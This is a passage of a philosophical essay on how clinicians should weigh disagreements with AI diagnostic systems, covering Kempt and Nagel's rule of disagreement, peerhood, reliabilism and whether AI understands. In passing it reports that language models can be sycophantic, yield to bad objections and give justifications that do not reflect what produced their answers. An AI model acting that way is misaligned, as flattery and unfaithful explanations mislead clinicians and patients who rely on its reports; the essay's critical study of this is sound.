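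Defenders reply that the doctor who read the file correctly can't tell that she did, since her colleague feels just as sure. Both sides can agree that the two doctors should go back to the file and explain their readings to each other. A doctor can't do this with an opaque classifier, and the most detailed proposal for using AI systems as peers centers on that difference.

### Three kinds of second opinion

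Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether AI systems could replace the doctors who give second opinions. They use the term broadly, for any further diagnosis, or criticism of the first one, that rests on an evaluation of the evidence. A casual tip from a colleague doesn't count. They sort second opinions by what prompts them:

- *Patient-initiated* opinions come from another doctor whom the patient asks to check a diagnosis or a treatment plan. That doctor may confirm the diagnosis, propose a different one, or point out that the evidence is too thin for any diagnosis.
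- *Physician-initiated* opinions are usually informal. A doctor who is unsure of herself asks a colleague. She has to hand over all her evidence, including what might count against her, and the colleague has to take as much care as if the case were his own.
- *Institutional* opinions are a matter of routine. In German breast cancer screening, an expert automatically checks the first doctor's reading, because doctors' readings vary widely and mistakes can lead to needless surgery or late treatment. Conferences at which several specialists discuss a patient also belong here, and so does the hospital board.

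Kempt and Nagel argue that in all of these cases the second doctor's view has the same weight as the first one's. Both are licensed physicians with the same evidence and the same duty of diligence. If they agree, the physician in charge can be more confident, but if they disagree, she may not dismiss the other view without justifying herself. The two doctors then exchange reasons, and ideally the final diagnosis comes with an explanation of why one view prevailed.

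On the equal weight view, the friends with the restaurant bill should lose confidence as soon as they hear each other's answers, before either has explained anything. Kempt and Nagel think that a peer in medicine must also be able to give reasons and respond to them.

### Why an opaque system falls short

Some programs could not give a second opinion even in principle. Kempt and Nagel use the cardiologist Eric Topol's five levels of automation. Programs at the two lowest levels only supply information or solve part of the problem. At the third and fourth levels, a program makes a complete diagnosis but people still decide on the treatment, so its work is comparable to a second doctor's. At the fifth level, the program also takes over treatment, so it has no physician to advise.

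But even a program that makes complete diagnoses gives no reasons that a doctor can challenge. A physician explains a diagnosis by citing evidence and medical theory, and a colleague can dispute either. She might also mention her track record, but Kempt and Nagel regard that as a general argument that does not bear on the particular disagreement. A machine-learning system relies on correlations in its training data, and no argument from the doctor will change its output. If she could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible, it would stop being a check on her own diagnosis.

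Software that explains another system's outputs helps only partly. The LIME method summarises which features of an input mattered most to the output, and Kempt and Nagel grant that this comes fairly close to giving reasons. But the doctor must use her own assumptions to interpret the summary, so some of the reasoning she takes from it is her own. They conclude that an interpretable system can provide additional evidence but not an independent second opinion.

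Kempt and Nagel published this argument about a year before ChatGPT appeared. A language model can write a justification for its diagnosis and revise it when a doctor objects, which at least looks like an exchange of reasons. The justification may not reflect what produced the diagnosis, and the model may change its answer after a bad objection as readily as after a good one. Still, the doctor can check a written justification against the patient's file, which she cannot do with a label alone. Their argument therefore applies fully to the hospital's classifier but only partly to language models.

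Kempt and Nagel argue that a good record can decide a disagreement in favour of one side but cannot resolve it. This answers a possible objection that accuracy matters more than reasons, so a system that a hospital has certified to diagnose as well as its physicians is as qualified as they are. They also object to a view they find in Braun and colleagues, that diagnoses are so uncertain that a deviating output is just more evidence for the physician to weigh. They reply that one could say the same about a human second opinion, which doctors treat as the assessment of an equal.

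This objection is weaker than it looks, because a colleague's opinion is evidence too, and the equal weight view is about how strong that evidence is. Kempt and Nagel's better point is that the physician cannot confirm the classifier's output or explain what is wrong with it, yet she has to justify whatever she does about it.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement", under which a physician has to get a second opinion from another physician if the system's diagnosis contradicts hers, but needs to do nothing further if it confirms hers. In their introduction, however, they require another opinion only when the system's output deviates too far from the first diagnosis. A hospital that adopted the rule would have to decide how much deviation is too much, for example whether diagnoses of two different stages of the same cancer count as a contradiction.

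The rule works similarly for each kind of second opinion. A patient who doubts her doctor could have a system review her file, then consult another physician only if the system and the doctor disagree. A physician who is unsure could do the same. In breast screening, the system could replace the second reader when it agrees with the first reader's assessment.

Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He sends back a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. That seems right, but she would be unlikely to forget it. If a third doctor then agreed with her, she might still worry that the dead colleague had noticed something she and the third doctor had missed. The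 rule leaves unclear whether the system's output keeps any weight once another physician has given an opinion.

Suppose one of the doctors says no and the classifier says yes, the disease is as likely as not beforehand, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the classifier 90%, as usual, the probability that the patient has the disease is 69%. If a second doctor, also right 80% of the time, says no as well, the probability falls to 36%. "No" is now more likely to be right, but a hospital that discharged the patient because two doctors agreed would be ignoring a risk of more than one in three.

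The rule is also hard to apply to the board, because Kempt and Nagel wrote it for one physician in charge. If all three doctors say no, the board can consult a fourth. If they split two to one, the doctor in the minority already agrees with the classifier and can give reasons for "yes", so the board may have the human second opinion it needs. Kempt and Nagel think the rule would suit diagnostic councils, but doubt that AI systems will join such councils in the foreseeable future.

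Doctors could also get around the rule by letting the system go first and then constructing a diagnosis to fit its output, as Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*. To prevent this, they suggest an appeal to professional ethics and software that responds only to a diagnosis the physician has already entered. The software matters more, because a diagnosis fitted to the system's output cannot confirm that output.

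The rule saves less labour than full automation would, because a physician must still make every initial diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel exempt places without doctors, where the rule would be of little use. They think that if laypeople there could use a diagnostic system, the need for medical care would outweigh the possible harm from misdiagnosis.

### Does agreement settle the matter?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to how the rule treats agreement, the part of it that looks most harmless. They argue that a physician has as much to justify when a second opinion agrees with hers as when it doesn't. She needs a reason for asking, for choosing this colleague, and for thinking that she learned something from him. More importantly, two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and only an exchange of reasons will reveal this. An opaque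 system can't give its reasons, so the physician doesn't know whether its output supports her diagnosis.

If this is correct, a hospital that follows the rule consistently has to call in another physician in every case, even when the system agrees with the first. Diagnosis would take longer than it did before the hospital bought the system, which Jongsma and Sand consider a substantial reason to reject the rule. They would rather make AI systems easier to interpret and train physicians to oversee them, for instance by watching for declining accuracy. They add that opacity is less worrying for relatively simple tasks, such as recognising skin cancer from its appearance.

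In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) repeat the objection and call the danger "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues. It occurs when a clinician and a system agree but are both wrong, which makes the clinician more certain of her mistake. This is the medical counterpart of Kelly's example of two doctors who misread the same file.

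Hirmiz, by contrast, treats disagreement with an AI system like disagreement with another clinician. She holds that either gives a clinician reason to pause and reassess both results, and that a clinician who carries on regardless has failed to meet the burden of proof the disagreement creates.

The earlier example of a single doctor and the classifier also supports checking disagreements more than agreements. The two were wrong in only 2 of their 74 agreements, while the doctor was wrong in 18 of the 26 disagreements. If the hospital can pay for only 26 further opinions, it should use them on the disagreements. Jongsma and Sand are right that an agreement can be mistaken, but it doesn't follow that every agreement needs as much checking as a disagreement.

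However, those figures depend on the errors being unrelated. If the doctor and the classifier tend to miss the same faint tumours, they will agree on a large share of their worst mistakes, and the rule will never flag those cases. The hospital could address this by sending a random sample of the agreed cases to another physician. This would take much less work than checking all of them, and it would show whether agreement is reliable enough to leave the rest unchecked.

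### Would another doctor help?

Lang, in another commentary on the proposal, asks whether physicians who request a second opinion actually exchange reasons. If they often do not, the system's inability to do so is a less important difference between it and a human colleague. A patient may take her scans to a second hospital and get a written verdict without the two doctors ever speaking. A busy physician may ask a trusted colleague "Does this look normal to you?" and be satisfied with a yes. The physician is then using her colleague much as she would use a classifier, as a source with a good record.

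Kempt and Nagel could answer that they are describing how doctors ought to treat second opinions. If the physician has doubts, she can still ask her colleague for his reasons, and he has to be ready to give them. This is an advantage over a classifier only if physicians do ask. In a hospital where a second opinion is a signature on a form, the rule would replace one unexplained verdict with another.

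The rule also makes poor use of an AI system in the cases where it has most to add. Hirmiz points out that AI systems draw on more data than any clinician could sort through. Suppose a classifier has learned to detect a tumour from a pattern too faint for the human eye. The physician finds the film normal, but the classifier returns "yes". Under the rule, a second physician then reads the film and also finds it normal. The doctors outvote the classifier two to one in the kind of case the hospital bought it for. They would do better to order a biopsy or another scan, because the result would not depend on what a doctor can see in the film.

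A second physician is more useful if the first one reasoned badly, for example by misreading the patient's history. So a hospital needs some idea of what has gone wrong before it chooses a remedy.

### What a disagreement with a system can be about

Some conflicts result from simple errors. A physician who enters the wrong cancer treatment from a patient's file has made a mistake she should correct. A program that misreads images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no symptoms has malfunctioned. Some philosophers would reserve the word "disagreement" for conflicts in which neither side has made such an error. They call a disagreement meaningful only if the physician can see how someone could reach the system's diagnosis from the evidence. She may still decide against it, but she should give a reason, as she would if she rejected a colleague's reasonable opinion.

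This distinction is useful after the fact, but during the dispute the physician may not know whether the program has malfunctioned, and she can't conclude that it has merely because she disagrees. The report of late-stage cancer is like the $280 bill, which is suspicious whatever one's own calculation. A classifier that flags a small shadow gives her no such sign of malfunction. The condition is also awkward for systems that detect what doctors can't, because their most valuable outputs would not count as meaningful disagreements.

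Pozzi and colleagues use an invented case to examine what the two sides disagree about. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in a lung artery. An untreated clot in the lung can be fatal, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and clots this small may not always need treatment. A system called PE-TER, whose recommendations are generally about as good as clinicians', recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without medication.

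Pozzi and colleagues reject three general policies for such cases. Deferring to the system gives too little weight to the patient's own account, which here includes a fear of bleeding, and to a clinician's tacit knowledge. Overruling the system discards information the hospital wanted from it. Laws and guidelines often require that people be able to overrule AI systems but, as Pozzi and colleagues complain, leave open when they should. They mention a roller-coaster crash at Alton Towers in England that seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system, though they know of little documentation of similar accidents with medical AI. Seeking a second opinion takes time the patient may not have. A second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, and even if the doctors settled their differences, they would still disagree with the system.

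In place of a single policy, Pozzi and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement:

- *What counts as evidence.* PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard what worries him.
- *How much the evidence weighs.* Both may know about the earlier bleeding but compare its risk with different baselines, and medicine may provide no objective standard for an acceptable risk.
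- *What matters.* A full dose avoids the risk from the clot, and monitoring avoids the risk of bleeding. Both are cautious choices, but about different dangers.

How the equal weight view applies depends on the source of the disagreement. If Dr. Parker has evidence that the system lacks, she should consider it alongside the system's output before asking whether the system is her peer. If the two weigh the same facts differently, the system's record may help show which weighting leads to better outcomes. But if the question is whether this patient should fear a clot more than a bleed, the system's accuracy gives it no authority, and the patient's own view should count most. A board can therefore ask its members exactly what they dispute before it asks how reliable anyone is.

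Pozzi and colleagues also think disagreement can be valuable because it can make doctors more cautious and lead them to repeat a test, reconsider a dose or refer the patient to another specialist. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor PE-TER had proposed. She also takes on a duty to be open with the patient about the clot and to monitor it.

This is plausible, but their case is hypothetical and they give no figures on whether patients do better when doctors respond this way. A compromise isn't automatically safer either, since a short course of treatment could expose the patient to bleeding and still leave the clot partly untreated. They also argue against any standard procedure for all disagreements, which leaves a night-shift doctor with little guidance. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old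 patient who may have either a serious heart condition or a milder stomach problem. The physician wants to send him home, but the system recommends admission. They ask, without answering, which disagreements need a resolution and whether doctors should tell the patient about them, but in this case someone has to decide within the hour whether to send him home.

### Does peerhood fit a source so different?

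Hirmiz argues that an AI system is not a doctor's peer under Kelly's definition. Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that terms such as intelligence and freedom from bias can accurately describe such a system. Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* denies that AI systems can have virtues in the human sense, although developers can design them to make physicians justify their judgments. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, however, observes that AI systems can act much like peers in many situations.

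Elga's definition leaves room for that, but giving both views equal weight makes most sense when the parties have the same evidence. If two doctors read the same file and reach opposite conclusions, at least one has probably misjudged it, and neither can tell which. If a classifier has only the film and a doctor has only the history, both may have judged their evidence well. Pozzi and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Maya Krishnan, describe sources that track different indicators as independent, so a conflict between them need not indicate a mistake on either side. The board should then try to combine the film and the history, because giving the two verdicts equal weight would lose information.

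A doctor and a classifier can also be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different films, because they use different methods. Suppose they disagree about 20 films, 10 blurred and 10 sharp. The doctor is right about 8 of the blurred films, and the classifier is right about 8 of the sharp ones. Each is right about 10 of the 20, so they are peers in Elga's sense for anyone who knows only the totals. A board that can see whether a film is blurred should favour the doctor on blurred films and the classifier on sharp ones. Two doctors with the same training are likely to find the same films difficult, so a colleague's overall record is a fair guide to most of his readings. A classifier may fail on films that any doctor would find easy, so the hospital has to find out which ones before its board can safely give the classifier's output equal weight.

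## AI as an instrument: the case against giving it any standing as an adviser

Some philosophers hold that a classifier doesn't judge that a patient is ill, any more than a thermometer judges that he has a fever, so it can't be a good or bad adviser. On this view, even a doctor who ranks the classifier as her inferior is mistaken, because she still treats it as something that judges the same question as she does, only worse.

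Treating a classifier as an instrument and ranking it as an inferior can lead to opposite results, though people easily confuse the two because both seem to keep doctors in charge. A doctor who ranks a colleague as her inferior keeps her own answer when they disagree. But if a child's forehead feels cool to her and the thermometer shows 39.5°C, she believes the thermometer. Calling the classifier an instrument therefore doesn't settle how much its output should count, but it does change how doctors handle a conflict with it. They don't owe an instrument a reply, but they do check that it works and that someone used it properly, and then ask what the reading means for this patient.

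*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on language models that display their reasoning, observes that people don't usually treat calculators, clocks or measuring instruments as epistemic authorities in the way they treat doctors. But the paper allows that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and can't do.

### The understanding requirement

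Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine set out the main argument against AI expertise in *Experts or Authorities?*. They oppose the claim, which Bjerring and Busch make about medicine, that people can have an obligation to rely on a highly accurate system. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and intellectual character of the knower. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, report the account of understanding that the argument uses. With that account filled in, it has five steps:

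1. An expert has more than right answers about her domain. She understands it, and she has certain intellectual abilities.
2. Someone who understands can recognise that a claim is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it.
3. AI systems do none of this, and they don't show the intellectual abilities either.
4. AI systems therefore can't be experts, however accurate they are.
5. Accuracy alone therefore gives a system no authority that would oblige people to adopt its output.

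Unlike a classifier that returns the same label, a radiologist who reports a tumour knows what a tumour is and what will happen if she is wrong, and she may phone the ward.

Philosophers disagree about which abilities an expert needs. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce contrasts accounts on which experts supply laypeople with information they lack with accounts on which experts contribute to the progress of their discipline, and he defends the latter. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Croce (2018) also grounds authority in abilities, and holds that different kinds of authority need different ones. The choice of account matters for AI because a classifier supplies information but doesn't advance radiology by itself. A program that produced new results in mathematics might meet the requirement to contribute to a discipline, even if nobody could tell whether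 it appreciated the significance of truth.

The argument's last step is its weakest. Doctors would be unreasonable to ignore a biopsy result, even though a biopsy has no understanding. They are obliged to take the result into account because it is strong evidence, and Bjerring and Busch could say the same about a classifier's output without calling the classifier an expert.

The argument is a stronger objection to preemption. Constantin and Grundmann say a layperson should set her own evidence aside because the authority has evaluated it better. If a classifier doesn't evaluate evidence at all, her only remaining reason to defer to it is its track record.

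Ferrario and his co-authors conclude that AI systems, including language models, can hold a weak authority in certain contexts but can't be experts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute for biomedical ethics (IBME).

### Hybrid agents

*Experts or Authorities?* also argues that a person who successfully appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid epistemic agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. The argument draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend over people and the things they use, as when someone does long division and keeps the intermediate results on paper. It also adapts Croce's work on the virtues of groups to a person and a machine. On this view, it is the pair that others should trust and may be obliged to defer to.

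How well a doctor does with a classifier depends on whether the doctor can tell when to overrule it. Suppose two doctors are each right in 80% of cases and the classifier is right in 90%, with unrelated errors. In 100 cases, each doctor disagrees with the classifier about 26 times and is right in 8 of those disagreements. One doctor has used the classifier for three years and has learned which of its mistakes to expect. If she can pick out four of those eight cases and otherwise follows the classifier, her final decision is right in 94 cases, compared with 90 for the classifier alone. The other doctor started on Monday. If he overrules the classifier in a random half of the disagreements, he is right in only about 85. A hospital that accepts the hybrid account should therefore measure how well its doctors do with the system, since the system's own accuracy may be a poor guide.

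A patient can use this account to decide whom to trust, but it helps the doctor less. She is half of the hybrid, so she can't defer to it, and she still has to decide whether to change her answer from "no" when the classifier's output is "yes".

On this view, if only one of the board's three doctors has mastered the classifier, she and the classifier together are the hybrid authority on films, and her colleagues have a reason to give her reading extra weight. If all three have mastered it, the whole board might form a single hybrid with the classifier. The adapted theory was originally about groups, so it extends easily to this case.

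### Causes and correlations

Kerasidou and Kerasidou also deny that AI is an authority in medicine, but they argue from what it can claim to know rather than from what kind of agent it is. They start from *Doctor Knows Best*, in which the philosopher Dylan Popowicz tries to explain how doctors can be authorities when medical decisions depend so heavily on patients' preferences and values. His answer, as they present it, is that a doctor can tell a patient what counts as a good reason, how strong the evidence is, and how to go about answering his question, rather than giving him a set of true beliefs to copy. She can do this because she knows how to use the method of medicine, and the authority ultimately belongs to that method.

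Medical scientists form and test hypotheses, hoping to find causes that hold generally. A machine-learning program instead searches large amounts of data for correlations. It doesn't need a prior theory of the disease, and the patterns it finds may hold only where the data came from. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that AI can't be an authority in medicine as long as the aims of medicine include knowing why something is so as well as that it is so. Until those aims change, they write, AI should "submit to the epistemic authority of medical practice" and be treated as one of doctors' tools, like the stethoscope and the X-ray machine.

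They answer London's example of lithium by arguing that medicine treats gaps in its causal knowledge as problems to work on, and that randomised trials are one way of working on them. Following the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, they add that pragmatic reasons, but not epistemic ones, may justify accepting something merely because it works.

This doesn't fully answer London. A randomised trial can show that lithium causes an improvement without showing how. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves say that evidence-based medicine puts such trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. A hospital could test its classifier in the same way, by randomly assigning patients to boards with or without it and comparing the patients' later health. It also seems wrong to call a record of accuracy a merely pragmatic reason. If the classifier is right nine times in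 ten, its "yes" gives the board reason to think the patient has the disease, whether or not that belief is useful.

The argument that AI systems learn correlations rather than causes is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. Suppose a system learns from hospital records that patients who received a certain drug died more often. Doctors may have given the drug only to the sickest patients, so a board that withheld it because of the correlation could do harm. To choose a treatment, the board needs to know what it would cause, whereas a reliable sign is enough for a diagnosis. Doctors rightly use a shadow on an X-ray to find a tumour, even though the shadow doesn't cause the tumour.

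Popowicz's account is also more open to treating AI output as authoritative than Kerasidou and Kerasidou allow. In a passage they quote, he says an opinion is authoritative because it results from a practice that is a good way of getting at the truth. He doesn't say there that such a practice has to start from a theory. If testing shows that a classifier is right often enough, its output seems to qualify as authoritative.

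### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view of this kind, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Because dose-AI is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

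Durán and Jongsma explain why they don't try to open the black box instead. Suppose developers add a second program that draws a heat map to show which parts of a film influenced the classifier. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the heat map represents what happened inside the classifier, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. The reasons for trust therefore have to come from outside the algorithm. They adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

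- *Verification and validation:* developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis:* researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact, such as a poor idealisation.
- *History:* the system, or the methods behind it, have succeeded or failed in earlier use.
- *Expert knowledge:* specialists evaluate the system and approve it or not.

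Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say that reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that a prominent worry among their critics was whether reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

Reliabilism fits the instrument view well. It implies only that a device can give us reason to believe something without understanding it, as thermometers always have. Durán and Jongsma want medical experts to stay at the centre of decisions, and they insist that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because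 antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say that they put safety first. In the same way, the hospital board could be justified in believing "yes" and still have to decide whether to treat.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They first discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action.

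### A reliable classifier and an unfamiliar patient

A generally reliable process can be unreliable in a particular case. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to take home an animal they can't see. A program reports, from a photograph, how likely the animal is to be a dog. It has a high success rate at telling dogs from wolves, but every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so it identifies wolves by the snow. If this animal is a wolf on grass, the program may mistake it for a dog, and the person may adopt it as a pet.

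Something similar could happen to the board. Suppose the hospital tested its classifier on 1,000 films, 50 of which showed patients with a severely curved spine, which shifts the lungs on the image. The classifier was right about 875 of the 950 ordinary films and 25 of the other 50, or 900 in total, so its 90% record is accurate. But if the board's patient has a severely curved spine, the classifier can be expected to be right only half the time.

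Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. The process that produced the "yes" belongs to several types. It is 90% reliable as a reading of a chest film, but only 50% reliable as a reading of a chest film with a curved spine. The narrower figure is more relevant to this patient, but it would mean very little if only three such films had been available. *Beyond Automation*, a framework for medical responsibility, makes the same point about probabilities, requiring doctors to ask whether a system's probability can count as knowledge for this decision, in this patient and under these conditions. Doctors must also be competent to evaluate distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use.

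Durán and Jongsma recognize that reliability varies with the setting. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Their indicators help with unfamiliar patients only if someone applies them at the right level. Validation shows the problem with curved spines if the hospital breaks its results down by type of patient. Robustness analysis would reveal the wolf program's flaw if its developers pasted a few wolves onto grass. A radiologist can see at once that the spine is unusual, but she can't tell from this how the classifier will respond to it.

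Comparing a classifier to a thermometer overstates how well we understand the classifier's limits. We know that a mercury thermometer is useless below about −39°C because mercury freezes at that temperature. Nobody has a comparable theory of where a classifier trained on a million X-ray films will fail. People have to find its limits by testing, and they may not think to test it on patients with curved spines.

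So the people who use the classifier need some understanding of it, even if it can give the board evidence without understanding anything itself. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025) goes further, arguing that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts. That seems too strong as a claim about every opaque system, since a hospital can test a system on patients very like this one. But if a wrong diagnosis could be fatal, a good overall record isn't enough for the board to say it knows the diagnosis is right. Before saying so, it should have a reason to think that this patient isn't one of the cases the system gets wrong, which the paper gives it grounds to worry about.

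### Can AI be both instrument and expert?

Alvarado treats AI as a technology but distinguishes it from ordinary tools. According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou, he calls it an epistemic technology because people design and use it in epistemic contexts such as diagnosis, it deals with epistemic content, and it carries out epistemic operations on that content. A stethoscope meets only the first of these conditions, because it brings sounds to the doctor's ear and leaves the inference to her. A classifier infers a diagnosis from a medical image, which the doctor would otherwise do herself. Ferrario and his co-authors add that an AI system learns from data, so its designers' knowledge and intentions don't fully determine what it does.

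This explains why people compare AI systems with experts but seldom compare stethoscopes with them. In 2026 the philosopher Boisseau attacked the comparison. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau mistakes its purpose. They say it was meant to establish that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections to it fail.

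A patient who can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning may still reasonably believe what she says. Someone might infer that the classifier is an expert too, but the requirement that experts have understanding would count against this. A weaker inference is that it can be reasonable to rely on a source whose workings you can't inspect. Reliabilism supports this inference, which doesn't depend on whether the source understands anything.

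Using the word "trust" here needs more justification. A patient who believes a cardiologist also relies on her licence, on colleagues who could challenge her, and on her having to answer for a mistake. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely accepted view that scientists who work together need to trust one another, not merely rely on one another. Opaque AI doesn't fit that view. Majszak and Sartori could answer that a doctor who consults a classifier needs only the narrower epistemic trust that Lange describes, which concerns the quality of the information. In that case, the analogy supports relying on a source, but we can infer little from it about the responsibilities that come with human expertise.

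Majszak and Sartori also contend that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". The hospital, for example, tests its classifier on films with known diagnoses, much as it would calibrate a scale, and the board then asks the classifier whether a patient has a disease, much as it would ask a specialist. When the classifier's answer differs from the doctors', they can check that it received the right film and that it works on patients like this one. If it passes, they can weigh its answer as they would an independent reading by someone with the same track record.

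### Treating AI as if it were a witness

Philosophers developed concepts such as testimony and authority for people. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and Ian Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present AI systems have no such intentions. Other philosophers have adapted these concepts to AI, as Hauswald did with authority, or added new ones, as Ori Freiman did with "AI-testimony".

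Bell prefers to keep the concepts unchanged and model AI systems as testifiers. He proposes that, to answer a particular question about a system, we treat it as if it were a human telling us things, without claiming that it literally testifies. He bases this method on Mary Hesse's account of how scientists reason with analogies. We list how the system resembles a human testifier and how it differs, and carry over only conclusions that depend on the resemblances.

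The board could imagine a radiologist in another city who is right 90% of the time, receives only the film, and sends back the single word "yes". They would take her answer seriously but remember that she never saw the patient's history. Both reactions also apply to the classifier, because they depend only on the source's record of accuracy and the information it received. The board might also expect the radiologist to call if the film looked odd, because she has a reputation to protect, but that expectation doesn't apply to the classifier. Kempt and Nagel use a similar analogy, a colleague who dies before he can explain his diagnosis, and critics can dispute it by pointing to a resemblance that doesn't hold.

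The method avoids a long argument about whether machines have minds, but its users still need to know the system well enough to tell which differences matter. Bell mentions that language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user. A council that consults one about a rent cap should therefore imagine an economist who likes to please whoever hired him, rather than a neutral one, and should avoid revealing which answer it hopes for.

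### Do language models understand?

The claim that an AI system lacks understanding needs a stronger defence for the language models of 2025 and 2026 than for a classifier, which returns only a label. These models explain their answers, compare rival diagnoses and respond to follow-up questions.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people form beliefs, test them and revise them, while a generative system has no internal way to test, withdraw or defend a claim. It uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of claims. The objection applies even when the system's answers are correct. It also implies that better systems will be more dangerous, because their readers receive finished answers with no visible trace of doubt or conflicting evidence.

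People's reactions to such answers make the problem worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see a model as humanlike and epistemically superior, and to defer to it. Lange distinguishes accounts that require an authority to be better placed than a person from accounts that require the person to perceive it as better placed. A display of reasoning could lead people to perceive a model as better placed when it isn't.

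The best argument on the other side comes from functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Bell notes that functionalist views seem to allow for mental states in AI, and that some philosophers, such as Cappelen and Dever in 2025, are optimistic about present systems. In medicine, the argument is that understanding pneumonia means being able to explain a patient's symptoms, work out what would follow if a test result were different, detect mistakes and deal with new patients. A model that did all this reliably would understand pneumonia, at least to that extent.

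A functionalist can also reply to *Epistemological Fault Lines* that a model that writes out its reasoning can propose a diagnosis, find that a blood test contradicts it, and drop it before answering. The model does this in text, but doctors test ideas on paper too. Critics can respond that the written steps may not have influenced the answer. That is a fair worry, but it concerns a particular model on a particular kind of case, and people can investigate it. It doesn't show that no language model could ever test a claim.

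Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that pragmatic understanding requires skills rather than abilities. If so, one impressive explanation is little evidence that a model understands, and we should look at how it performs when the circumstances vary. A hospital could take 40 old cases with known diagnoses and prepare two altered copies of each, one with a change that should reverse the diagnosis and one with a change that should make no difference. A model that understood the cases would change its answer only for the first copy. It should also keep a correct answer when a doctor raises a bad objection.

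Current models would probably have trouble with this test when images are involved, since even the best systems failed most of the ClinEdge cases. These failures are evidence that the models lack skilled understanding of these cases, but not that language models understand nothing. Whether a language model meets the understanding requirement therefore depends on the task, and on whether understanding consists only of what a system can do or requires something more.

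No test of this kind would satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires appreciating why truth matters. Hirmiz also appeals to understanding, though to put AI in a category of its own. But a burnt-out radiologist might stop caring whether her reports are true and still be right as often as before. The board would have as good a reason as ever to believe her reading of an ordinary film. Her colleagues, however, could no longer count on her to notice something strange about a patient and tell them, so they would have to watch for that themselves.

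## AI in a category of its own: epistemic nudges and quasi-partners

An AI system may detect patterns that no doctor can see yet miss something about a patient that any doctor would notice. The ranks of superior, peer and inferior, which philosophers devised for people, seem to fit such a system badly. Hirmiz therefore puts AI decision-support systems in a new category, the epistemic nudge. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, suggest instead that people treat a system as a partner in reasoning while knowing that it isn't one.

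### The argument by elimination

Hirmiz focuses mainly on opaque systems, which recommend a diagnosis or treatment without explaining why. She rules out all three ranks, starting with superior, which she rejects for a practical reason and an epistemic one.

The practical reason is that if clinicians always defer to a system, it has in effect replaced them. Hirmiz opposes replacing them on other grounds, including the risk that nobody would be responsible for the resulting harm. She concludes that hospitals shouldn't treat a system as a superior even if it is one, which leaves open whether it is. A hospital could refuse to let its classifier decide and still tell its doctors that the classifier is usually right when they disagree with it.

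The epistemic reason is that having a lot of information is different from understanding it. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a child knows that faulty wiring burned down his house but doesn't understand how faulty wiring causes fires. Someone who understands an event knows its causes and can often work out what would have happened if those causes had been different. According to Hirmiz, people show understanding by explaining things, which an opaque system can't do. A second program might generate explanations of the system's output, but she regards these as attempts to rationalise the output, which don't show whether the system itself can explain anything.

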